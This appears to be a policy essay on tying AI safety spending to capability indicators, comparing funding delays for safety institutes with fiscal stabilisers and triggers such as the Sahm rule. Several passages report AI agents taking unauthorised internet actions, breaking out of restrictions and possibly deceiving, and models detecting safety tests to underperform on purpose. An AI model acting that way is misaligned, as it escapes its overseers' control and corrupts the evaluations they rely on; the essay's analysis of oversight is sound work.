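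Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He dated the faster progress that worried him to "roughly this summer", so the company took perhaps three months to decide. Five days after the essay, Anthropic still described the embedded evaluators as a plan.

### Public institutes

On 24 April 2023, less than six weeks after GPT-4's release, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June and later wrote that the taskforce's department had employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. By September he had assembled a small research team. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) and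 published its first test results in May 2024, almost 13 months after the government announced the money.

The institute's grants have also taken time. It opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025 and announced the first awards in February 2026. Researchers had to write proposals, reviewers had to compare them, and universities still had to recruit for some projects.

According to 刘, the institute reported in early August 2026 that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine cybersecurity evaluation, and that some of their behaviour might have been deceptive. The government announced the additional £120 million in October, less than three months later. That is quick for a public budget, perhaps because the annual Budget happened to be due. If recruitment takes as long as it did in 2023, a team paid from the new money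 would start work around March 2027.

The American institute had a slower start. The Commerce Department announced it on 1 November 2023, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress provided up to $10 million in March 2024, a year after the release of GPT-4. The institute signed agreements for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in August 2024. That November, it and its British counterpart jointly published a test of a new Anthropic model, the American institute's first test of a new model.

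The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By then Congress had funded the government for fiscal year 2025 largely by extending the previous year's levels. President Trump signed the law funding the centre for fiscal year 2026 in January 2026, nearly four months after that year began. American agencies normally start preparing a budget request about 18 months before the fiscal year begins, so planning for the year that began on 1 October 2026 would have started in the spring of 2025, long before the July incidents.

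The table lists the cases. The starting point for the three from 2023 is the release of GPT-4, although none of those decisions was a response to GPT-4 alone.

| Case | Capability or warning appeared | Recognised | Resources decided | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, £100 million | March 2023 | March 2023, when the government promised a taskforce | April 2023 | Research team by September 2023 |
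| US institute, up to $10 million | March 2023 | May 2023, when the White House met developers' chief executives | March 2024 | First published model test in November 2024 |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | August 2022 inside OpenAI, March 2023 in public | By May 2023, when OpenAI wrote about governing superintelligence | July 2023 | Some by December 2023; reportedly never in full |
| OpenAI's new monitoring | July 2026 | July 2026 | By 18 August 2026 | By 18 August 2026 |
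| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Summer 2026 | By 12 September 2026 | 12 September 2026 | Still planned on 17 September 2026 |
| UK institute, extra £120 million | July 2026 | Early August 2026 | October 2026 | Around March 2027 at the 2023 pace |

Six cases are too few for a reliable average, and they are the ones that attracted attention. But they suggest that speed doesn't depend simply on whether a government or a company is deciding. Britain decided within six weeks in 2023, whereas Congress took a year. OpenAI moved very quickly after an embarrassing incident but, by most accounts, did not keep a promise it had made in calmer circumstances.

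### How much capability changes during a delay

A month of delay matters more when models improve faster. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a delay of m months corresponds to about 14 × m / 12 points. A nine-month delay corresponds to about 10.5 points.

Epoch AI originally estimated that task length doubles with every 5 points, so a gain of 10.5 points is about 2.1 doublings, or roughly a 4.3-fold increase. If the best model when the warning appeared could complete ten-hour tasks, the best model by the time the money was in use could complete 43-hour tasks.

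| Delay | Rise in the top score | Doublings of task length | Task length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.9 points | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 9 months | 10.5 points | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 12 months | 14 points | 2.8 | 7.0 |

These figures describe the recent pace. Before September 2024, the index rose by only about 6 points a year. The American institute published its first model test 20 months after GPT-4's release. Applying the rate for each period gives a rise of 11 to 12 points at the frontier over those 20 months. At the newer rate, the frontier would rise that much in about ten months, so an institute that works as fast as it did in 2023 and 2024 is now roughly twice as late in terms of capability.

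The conversion to task length is the weaker part of the calculation. If the index rises 14 points a year and each doubling of task length corresponds to 5 points, task length doubles about every 4.3 months. METR's 2025 study found a doubling roughly every seven months, according to a Tom's Hardware article on AI self-improvement. At that slower pace, nine months would bring 1.3 doublings, or a 2.4-fold increase in task length. The two rates come from different periods, and the relation between the index and task length may have changed since Epoch estimated it. Task length plausibly grows by a factor of two to four during a nine-month delay, if progress has not accelerated further.

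METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that it may have. If the top score began to rise by 28 points a year, it would gain 21 points in nine months. That is 4.2 doublings, which would multiply task length by about 18. This is only an illustration, because METR studied one company's internal progress and did not use Epoch's scale. Still, doubling the rate squares the multiplier, which is uncomfortable for anyone planning a budget.

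Task length is only an indirect measure of danger, and Amodei gives a more direct estimate of the time available. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the July incident could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. On that estimate, a nine-month delay could use up all the warning time. However, this is one executive's judgement, he has a policy to promote, and he presents it as a worry without giving a probability.

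He proposes slowing the improvement of models so that each month of delay matters less. If the top score rose by 7 points a year, it would rise 5.25 points during a nine-month delay, as much as it now rises in four and a half months. A release rule shortens the delay itself, and a developer or government could do both.

### Which delays a release rule could remove

A rule could remove most of the time spent deciding. The largest possible saving in the table is the year between GPT-4's release and the first American appropriation. But the United States had no institute for the first seven and a half months of that year, so an automatic payment in March 2023 would have had no recipient. For the extra British money in 2026, a rule could have saved up to three months, or about 3.5 points.

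OpenAI responded seven weeks after the July 2026 incident, so a rule could have saved far less time there if the delay is measured from the incident. The case for a rule depends on measuring from an earlier date, when the agents became able to break out of a test environment. They must have had that ability before they used it, so the delay from that date was longer than seven weeks, though nobody has published the date. A commitment tied to capability might have paid for the monitoring before anything went wrong.

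An automatic rule can remove only part of the recognition lag, because a public index usually scores a model when it is released or later. OpenAI's managers had Astra's test results on 7 August, while a regulator relying on public scores would have had to wait. For the people with the best information, a rule tied to a public index could be slower than using their own judgement.

Hiring, building and research take time even after a prompt decision. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, gives an unusually detailed example. By 2 April 2026 the company had begun work on two ambitious security projects. One was to explore how research would work under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other was to verify that a model's outputs came from a specific set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The first phase was due on 15 May. On 5 May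 Anthropic moved the date to 30 September because it wanted the same resources for broader security improvements. On 19 October it reported that it had broadly achieved the goals, with working prototypes, but had not focused on the matching physical security controls.

That is more than six months from the start of work to a prototype. Part of the delay came from a decision about priorities, and a rule reserving staff for the two projects might have prevented it. But the rule would have left fewer people for the broader improvements, which Anthropic judged more valuable for safety. Building and testing took the rest of the time, and no trigger would have shortened that work.

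The broader improvements are due by 1 July 2027. In the same document, Anthropic calls it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. It expects to have completed most of its goals by then, but these dates mean it could meet a major security goal several months after the capability appears. To avoid such a gap, the work would need to start earlier, because a payment made on the day the capability appeared would come too late.

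Some of the outside lag may shrink as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic built an automated system to search for ways past its biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with outside researchers competing for rewards. Across 24 combinations of question and classifier, the system matched the best human submission once and beat it 23 times. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the competition took weeks to months. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covers only one narrow kind of test. Where such results hold, extra computing power can produce findings within days, so a three-month wait for approval would become most of the total delay.

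Other work still depends on people. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring of completed agent activity flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers receive about 50 with the highest priority. More computing power could let machines examine more transcripts, but a company that wanted people to read 500 a week would have to find and train reviewers, which takes time. A developer could shorten the delay by recruiting before the trigger, but it would then be paying people who may not yet have enough to do.

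OpenAI's 2023 pledge was delayed in a different way, after the company had decided to make it. That decision came within four months of GPT-4's release, and the company already had chips and a research team. According to *Fortune*'s sources, its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power over the following months. A release rule would have helped only if it had removed the leaders' power to decide on those requests.

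## Where the fiscal model fits AI and where it fails

Committing to spending in advance and tying the amount to a measurement works for recessions partly because of how recessions behave. AI capability behaves differently in several ways, some more important than others.

### Matching the kinds

| Fiscal policy | Closest AI counterpart | What changes the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional tax | A fixed share of computing power for safety | Growth in the developer's computing power |
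| Semi-automatic stabiliser | A share that steps up when a capability score crosses a set value | The published score |
| Discretionary stimulus | Money voted or reassigned after an incident | A new decision |

A fixed share of compute for safety grows with total compute, as OpenAI's monitoring overhead does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose computing power doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share would also double every six months. But a developer that found a better training method could build a much stronger model on the same chips without adding any compute for safety.

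AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) comes closer to a semi-automatic stabiliser. The group, which forecasts AI progress, suggests a compute floor for safety research that starts at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities. The floor would rise to about 25% once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress, and the government would adjust it using a measure such as the ECI. But the proposal doesn't specify a score at which the floor would rise, so officials would still have to decide each time.

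Some developers have already set triggers for safety measures without setting budgets for them. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must have certain safeguards in place, and delays deployment or development until it does. The developer still has to find the money for the safeguards, but the commitment can bring spending forward. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to increase hiring greatly to be ready for the next level of its own policy.

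*AI's Automatic Stabilizers* (2024), a post from the American think tank AEI, uses "automatic stabilisers" in a different sense. It argues that consumer protection, property and contract law, liability for harm, product recalls, insurance and agencies' existing powers will restrain AI even if Congress does nothing. In February 2023, for example, the US road-safety regulator compelled Tesla to recall more than 300,000 vehicles for a software update. Most of these mechanisms respond to harm or complaints, and none reserves resources for safety research.

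Two AI developers have proposed ordinary fiscal stabilisers, but these would support workers and would not pay for safety work. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out responses to unemployment at about 5%, 10% and unprecedented levels.

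### A trend with no recovery

Total spending on unemployment benefit shrinks when people find work, but a safety budget tied to the record ECI score would have no similar way to shrink, because a record cannot fall. Epoch AI lists 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026, rising from about 137 to 162.

Suppose a developer devotes 8% of its computing power to safety and commits to adding one percentage point for each point the index rises. If the index rises 14 points a year, the share reaches 50% in three years. If total computing power also doubles every six months, the amount devoted to safety will by then be 400 times what it was at the start. It is hard to imagine a developer keeping that commitment.

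But governments do have automatic rules for quantities that keep rising. In a 2021 survey of pensions, De Tavernier and Boulhol found that about two-thirds of OECD countries adjust some part of their systems automatically, and that seven link the conditions for retirement to life expectancy. Finland raises its retirement age by two-thirds of each gain in life expectancy, so if people live 12 months longer, they work eight months longer and have four more months of retirement.

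A safety rule could divide growth in the same way. A developer with 100 units of computing power, 8 of them for safety, might reserve 15% of any units it adds for safety. At 200 units in total, 23 would be for safety, or 11.5%. The share would keep rising as the developer grew, but would never pass 15%.

De Tavernier and Boulhol conclude that automatic pension rules overshoot and undershoot less than discretionary changes with the same target, but cannot replace reform in a scheme that starts out of balance. An automatic rule for AI safety spending would have the same weakness, because a developer that spends half of what it should on safety will still spend half after both amounts have doubled. Pension rules have also proved hard to keep. Spain suspended its automatic adjustments and the Netherlands temporarily froze its retirement age, according to a 2019 OECD review of pension reforms.

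Another remedy is to respond to the gap between an outcome and its planned path instead of to the outcome's level. *Adding Quantity Certainty to a Carbon Tax through a Tax Adjustment Mechanism* (Hafstead, Metcalf and Williams, 2017) describes carbon taxes that rise when emissions exceed a planned path. Switzerland's carbon levy started at 12 francs a tonne in 2008 and rose to 36 francs by 2012. The law would raise it to 60 francs in 2014 if emissions in 2012 were above 79% of their 1990 level. For 2018 the law set two possible increases, to 96 francs if emissions exceeded 73% of the 1990 level and to 120 francs if they exceeded 76%.

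An AI version might require a developer's monitors to catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts by the time the record ECI score reaches 180. If they caught fewer, the safety share would rise by four points until they met the target. This rule could switch off while capability was still rising, but only if the tests measured safety well. Hafstead and colleagues also recommend a finite period for such a mechanism, because targets set too far ahead become speculative. They suggest at least ten to fifteen years for carbon, but the period for AI would surely have to be much shorter.

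The need for safety work may stop rising. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) uses "safety tax" to mean the investment in safety needed to stay safe. He expects it to be low for early systems about as capable as people, which have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. He expects it to peak with mildly to moderately superintelligent systems, when AI may have automated capability research far more than safety research, and then to fall as researchers, with AI's help, work out how to build safe systems. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this, but if he is right, a share that only rises with the score will eventually be too high.

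Gan raises a different doubt about escalation. In his main scenario, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls by at least 10% a month, because safety knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. This assumes that safety research does not become more productive as models improve. The ratio could rise only if that productivity more than tripled over the scenario's 18 months. Such an increase may be possible, since Amodei argues that current models already make safety research far more productive.

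### Friedman's condition on a trend

Friedman's inequality compares variances, which can mislead when there is a trend, because a constant shortfall in safety work has zero variance. The mean squared shortfall is a better measure because it includes both the average shortfall and the variation around it.

Let G be the shortfall in safety work without a rule and P the work that the rule adds, in the same units. The rule helps if the mean of (G − P)² is smaller than the mean of G². Writing μ for averages, σ for standard deviations and ρ for the correlation between G and P, the condition is

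(μG − μP)² + σP² − 2ρσGσP < μG².

Good timing means a positive ρ here, because P is subtracted from the shortfall. If both averages are zero, the condition reduces to ρ > σP / (2σG), which is Friedman's inequality with the sign reversed.

With a large average shortfall, timing matters much less. If μG = 4, μP = 3 and both standard deviations are 1, the mean squared shortfall is 17 without the rule. It falls to 3 when releases are uncorrelated with the swings in need, and to 5 even with the worst possible timing, ρ = −1. Safety money that arrives late still reduces a shortfall that has kept growing in the meantime, whereas late stimulus can push an economy in the wrong direction.

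Delay does a different kind of harm when the need grows steadily. If it grows by g a month and resources always arrive d months late, the shortfall is g × d for as long as the trend lasts. A designer who knew both numbers could remove the shortfall by releasing everything d months earlier, so a timetable would work as well as an indicator. De Tavernier and Boulhol report that the Czech Republic and Slovakia were raising their retirement ages on timetables in 2021.

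So the case for an indicator depends on how unpredictable the trend is. In June 2024, the record ECI score was 130. A planner who extended the earlier trend of 6 points a year would have forecast 142 for June 2026, but the record reached 162. A timetable built on that forecast would have been 20 points behind, while a rule that followed published scores would have adjusted within weeks of each release.

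### What the spending acts on

When people lose their jobs, unemployment benefit supports their household income. If that also steadies demand, fewer people lose their jobs and the trigger for the spending weakens. Safety spending triggered by AI capability does not necessarily weaken its trigger in this way.

Whether it does depends largely on where the computing power comes from. In Gan's model, a developer starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. If it moves computing power from customers to safety, every capability date stays the same and the score keeps rising as before. Moving it from capability research delays progress, but not by much. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so halving the research share slows research to about 71% of its previous speed. Because total computing power keeps growing, 18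 months of development then takes 22.1 months. By the same formula, cutting the research share from 50% to 40% adds about 1.3 months.

Moving computing power from customers to safety could even speed up capability progress. The AI Futures Project's modelling assumes that devoting 25% of computing power to safety advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% directly on them. If a fifth of all safety work spills over like this, moving 10 percentage points of computing power from customers to safety adds the equivalent of 2 points to capability research. Moving those 10 points from capability research to safety instead removes a net 8. A 2026 proposal from the think tank IFP takes the second approach. If automated AI research passed a risk threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources from it into safer research or into spreading the use of existing AI.

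The best reply is that safety spending aims to reduce danger, and it can succeed at that without slowing capability. Gan writes the monthly risk of catastrophe as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

F is capability and Ḟ is its rate of growth. The function h is the risk from using a model of that capability for a month, and k is the risk from each further step in capability. S is accumulated safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the risk. Safety spending raises S, so it can lower λ while F is rising.

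Like the benefits in McKay and Reis's model, a release rule could be worthwhile as protection even if it stabilised nothing. The remaining problem is that a capability score doesn't measure S. A falling unemployment rate shows that fewer people need benefits, but a rising ECI score would look the same whether the last release of funds had halved the risk or achieved nothing.

### What safety research yields

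Economists disagree about the effects of benefits, but they have many years of data on payments and spending to study. By contrast, Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard."

Gan's numbers come from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which gave an example in which full-speed development carried a 75% chance of AI takeover and strict regulation reduced it to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk that far. He also assumes that half of safety learning continues without dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety. On these assumptions, doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth,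 and quadrupling it to 20% speeds it up by half.

A promise about outcomes depends heavily on such guesses. In the *Risk Ceilings* scenario, safety knowledge has to halve the final model's risk almost six times to meet a monthly risk limit. This takes 17.2 months if all computing power goes to safety, and development may last at most 30 months. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan estimates, the halvings take more than 34 months, and the developer cannot meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

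De Tavernier and Boulhol argue that automatic rules suit pensions because nobody knows exactly how far populations will age, but people understand quite well what ageing does to a pension system. For AI, there is a published score for the trend, but the effect of safety spending is mostly guesswork.

A developer can still commit to an amount without knowing how much safety it will produce. Gan tested constant shares fixed before anyone knows how productive safety research is, and compared them with constant shares chosen with that knowledge. Committing early did only slightly worse in those tests, unless safety work also advanced capability. Although these results come from a model, they give some support to fixing the share in advance, but not to telling the public that a given share will make AI safe.

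### Learning from failures

The United States has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, and its institutions learned from some of them. When a stimulus failed, economists could study it before the next downturn.

A severe AI failure might leave no opportunity to learn from it. The AI Futures Project argues that evaluation after the fact does not work when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable. Gan models catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, and even a 1% monthly risk of such an event adds up to about 11% over a year.

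Irreversibility makes a good rule harder to design, but it also strengthens the case for committing early, because money voted after the catastrophe would be useless. Developers can learn from less serious failures, such as the July 2026 incidents. They can also build in a margin, so that a commitment takes effect when a model seems to be getting close to a dangerous capability. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, developers usually test for such capabilities with tasks easier than the real danger, such as answering questions about biology instead of producing a weapon.

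The mean squared shortfall penalises too much safety work as heavily as too little. If too little could cause an irreversible failure, a designer should accept some waste and set the trigger early. But researchers and chips held ready for a danger that comes late, or never comes, could have done other work.

### Who moves the indicator

One American losing a job raises the national unemployment rate by less than a millionth of a percentage point, but the record ECI score depends on a handful of companies. Of Epoch AI's 13 records from September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI set ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. A developer that expected to lose computing power if it set a new record could delay a release or train a model to underperform on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on the tested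 tasks and by having AI systems review the company's research.

It can also be useful for those being measured to have influence over an indicator. Swiss polluters could help to avoid a higher carbon levy by emitting less, which was the purpose of the law. A developer that avoided a trigger by building a less capable model would give safety researchers more time. The harm comes when developers can easily change the score without changing the model.

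### When the model transfers

The fiscal model is a reasonable guide to releasing AI safety resources under these conditions:

- Capability growth is uncertain enough for an indicator to do better than a timetable.
- The starting level of safety work is adequate, or a separate decision corrects it first.
- The rule has an end date or a stopping condition that can be met while capability is still rising.
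- The developer promises an amount of safety work, and claims to slow capability only if the resources come from capability research.
- The trigger comes early enough for people to finish the work before the dangerous capability arrives.
- Changing the score without changing the model is difficult, or costs more than paying for the safety work.

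## Choosing the capability indicator and setting the trigger

Several public programmes already release money when a published number crosses a set value. Their records suggest four tests for an indicator, though few indicators do well on all four. The indicator should be timely, so that the money arrives while it can still help. Its publisher should rarely revise it. The people who gain or lose from the release should find the indicator hard to influence. And it should be closely tied to the harm the money is meant to prevent.

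### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm introduced her rule in a 2019 paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, on using fiscal policy in recessions, according to Luckbox's *Sahm Wrote the Rule on Recessions. So What’s Her Forecast?*. The government would send payments to households as soon as the unemployment rate showed that a recession had probably begun, without waiting for the official dates. The formula is

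S = U − Umin,

where U is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months and Umin is the lowest such average in the previous 12 months. The trigger is S ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

American unemployment was 4.0% in May 2024, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.60%, so S was 0.53, the figure Sahm published in *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator (SAHMREALTIME)*. Averaging prevents one odd month from setting off the payments. The baseline is the recent low rather than the natural rate. Sahm notes that revisions to the unemployment rate are small and predictable, since government statisticians make them once a year, in January.

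The Sahm rule has a good record. Luckbox's review found that it had been right every time since the early 1970s and off by a few months only twice since 1950. But the July 2024 signal was probably a false alarm. ConvexTrade, a market-data company, noted in 2026 that no official recession had followed. Unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work, not because of mass layoffs. By June 2026 the rule's reading had fallen to 0.07.

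A lower trigger would give earlier warnings but more false ones. The encyclopedia article *Sahm rule* reports that economists and commentators have suggested values from 0.3 to 0.4, and that 0.4 would cut the average delay from about three months to one. On Sahm's published readings, a 0.4 trigger would have gone off in June 2024, and the reading passed 0.4 again in November 2025, at 0.43. There is no reading for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the unemployment survey, so even a rule that uses official statistics needs a fallback for a missing month.

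### Extended benefits and pandemic bonds

Congress created the Extended Benefits programme in 1970 to add 13 or, in some cases, 20 weeks of unemployment benefit in states with high unemployment. Its basic trigger is the insured unemployment rate, the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of insured jobs. The rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 120% of its level in the same weeks of the previous two years. People who have used up their regular benefits drop out of this count, even though the extension is meant for them. Many other unemployed workers never qualify for benefits, so the insured rate is much lower than the ordinary unemployment rate, and extensions have often started late or not at all.

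States can adopt a second trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate. The rate must average at least 6.5% over three months, and that average must be at least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years. Most states had not adopted this trigger when the recession began in December 2007, partly because they normally pay half the cost. Many adopted it after February 2009, when Congress temporarily offered to pay the full cost.

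The comparison with earlier years also stops the extension too soon. Suppose unemployment in a state jumps from 5% to 9% and stays there. At first 9% is 180% of the earlier rate, so the extension starts. Two years later, both comparison years are at 9%, so the ratio is 100% and the extension ends, even though unemployment has not fallen. In December 2010 Congress let states look back three years instead of two, which only postponed the problem. By September 2012 almost every state had lost the extension, while national unemployment was still about 8%.

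The World Bank's pandemic bonds failed mainly because they paid out too late. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of them and arranged $105 million of similar insurance. Investors earned high interest, but some or all of their money would go to poor countries if an outbreak met published criteria. For a coronavirus, the bonds paid out only if at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, at least 250 people had died, including at least 20 in a second country, and deaths were still growing.

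The World Health Organization declared covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The firm that did the calculations confirmed on 17 April that the outbreak met all the criteria for the bonds to pay out. By then covid-19 had killed more than 100,000 people. The payout was about $196 million. An earlier Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the bonds, because too few of the deaths were in a second country.

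Death counts suited the investors because the World Bank could not easily influence them, but deaths are a late sign of an epidemic. The bonds and Extended Benefits also shared the design flaw of requiring several conditions to hold at once, so a delay in any one of them held up the money.

### Six possible indicators

| Indicator | When outsiders could know it | Main source of error | Tie to harm |
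|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Days or weeks after a model's release | Margins of several points, and changes to old scores | General ability only |
| METR's time horizon | Around release | Too few long tasks | Closer, for AI that works unsupervised |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Before release, if the developer shares them | Judgement about what a result means | Close |
| Training compute | Before training ends | Better training methods | Weak |
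| AI's share of AI research | When a developer publishes it | Grading by the developer's own AI | Close, for the speed of progress |
| Incident counts | After the harm | Unreported incidents | Direct but late |

An outside group publishes ECI scores promptly, but they are never quite final. Epoch AI notes that new results for one model can shift another's score. The index's method also changed in 2026, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166, but Epoch's later figure is 169. That three-point difference, whatever its cause, equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. The margin of error on a single score can be even wider. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range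 equal to almost six months of progress.

Epoch may also revise the scores that fix its scale, which are 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A contract could guard against this by defining a trigger of 205 as GPT-5's score plus 2.75 times its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though this would not protect against a change in the benchmarks.

One overall score can also hide differences between skills. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. On the general index, Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Only Astra would therefore have reached a trigger of 165 on the general index, and only Fable 5.1 on the software version. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models can score low despite great ability in their field, so a model built for hacking could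 be dangerous while scoring well below the trigger.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, but METR is running short of tasks that are hard enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. A trigger of 40 hours could not take effect until METR had built longer tasks, however capable the models became. Models reach the limits of other tests just as fast. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. The ECI is less vulnerable to this problem because Epoch can add harder benchmarks, provided somebody keeps writing them.

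Dangerous-capability tests are much closer to the harm, but people can disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. To meet it, capabilities must improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from her METR colleagues' findings that the company has probably already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had passed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this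 view nearly four months after that date.

A more exact definition does not necessarily make a threshold easier to measure. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) counts AI agents as automating most of a developer's research if losing them would hurt productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. No company is likely to test this directly, so the answer would depend on staff estimates. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, question design and framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action.

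Training compute is the only one of the six indicators that developers can know before a model exists. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model trained at the threshold two years from now would match one trained today with nine times as much compute. Developers can also improve a model by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to training compute.

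The share of AI research done by AI bears directly on how fast capability will grow. IT之家 reports that Anthropic measured this share by drawing about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how much of each kind of work AI did, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, AI led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

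If that share follows an S-shaped curve from 1% in February, it passed 10% around June and would have passed 50% in October. A rule that checked it twice a year could miss most of the rise. The measure also depends on one company's records and on grading by that company's own AI, so an outside auditor would have to repeat the work before anyone released money based on it.

A speed-up in research work produces a smaller speed-up in capability. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better training methods. Under that assumption, progress in those methods grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Overall capability progress would only about double in speed, because it also depends on the computing power used for training. If staff report working ten times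 faster, the index might be rising only twice as fast as before.

Incident counts are the easiest indicator to explain to legislators, but they can lag behind events. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superhuman AI, report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents began breaking out of their restrictions within OpenAI in May 2026, well before the July attack, but that OpenAI disclosed little until the end of July. A public count would have missed the May incidents for more than two months. It would also penalise developers who monitor their systems carefully, because they find more incidents to report.

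### Unreleased models and deliberate underperformance

An indicator that covers only released models lags by however long developers keep their best models unreleased. A seven-month delay, like GPT-4's, would now equal about 8 points on the ECI, or 16 if progress has doubled in speed.

The AI Futures Project recommends that auditors see test results for internal models, and that the index include some private benchmarks, which are harder for developers to prepare for. This seems feasible, since Anthropic already keeps an internal version of the ECI, which METR used in its assessment. An auditor would need only to certify whether the company's best model was above the trigger, without publishing the score of an unreleased model.

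Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with, because a model might detect that it is being tested and do worse on purpose even if its developer never trained it to. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a Decoder report in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. A rule should therefore treat a suspiciously low score as missing data rather than proof of low capability.

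The same fallback could apply to suspicious scores and to months without data. Until a reliable result is available, the rule could use the last trusted score, increased at the trend rate. For example, if the last trusted score was 174 and there had been no reliable result for six months, the rule would use 181. A developer would then gain nothing by delaying a test, unless its models were improving faster than the trend.

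### The proposal for ECI 205

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, offers an unusually specific trigger. The pseudonymous author, writing on the discussion forum LessWrong, wants developers to devote 25% of their computing power to safety by the time the index reaches 205, and more as capability rises further. The 25% comes from nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of capital costs.

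The figure of 205 depends on comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl nuclear accident at $700 billion, and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The best public model at the time of the hack scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because 5 points once corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Chernobyl was about 117 to 233 times as costly as the hack, which is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding those points to 169 gives 203 to 208.

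ptd calls the assumption about doubling heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If danger doubled every 3 points, the same disasters would give a trigger of 190 to 193. If it doubled every 10, the range would be 238 to 248. One hack is also little evidence of what a model scoring 169 can do. So 205 is best read as a starting point for negotiation, and ptd presents it as a modest commitment that could set a precedent for stronger ones.

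The timing is a more serious problem. The record, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on 9 November 2026, is 31 points short of the trigger. At 14 points a year, closing that gap would take 2.2 years, until late January 2029. ptd cites an AI Futures Project model in which AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives at a score of about 210. The index would reach that level in June 2029, only about four months after the trigger.

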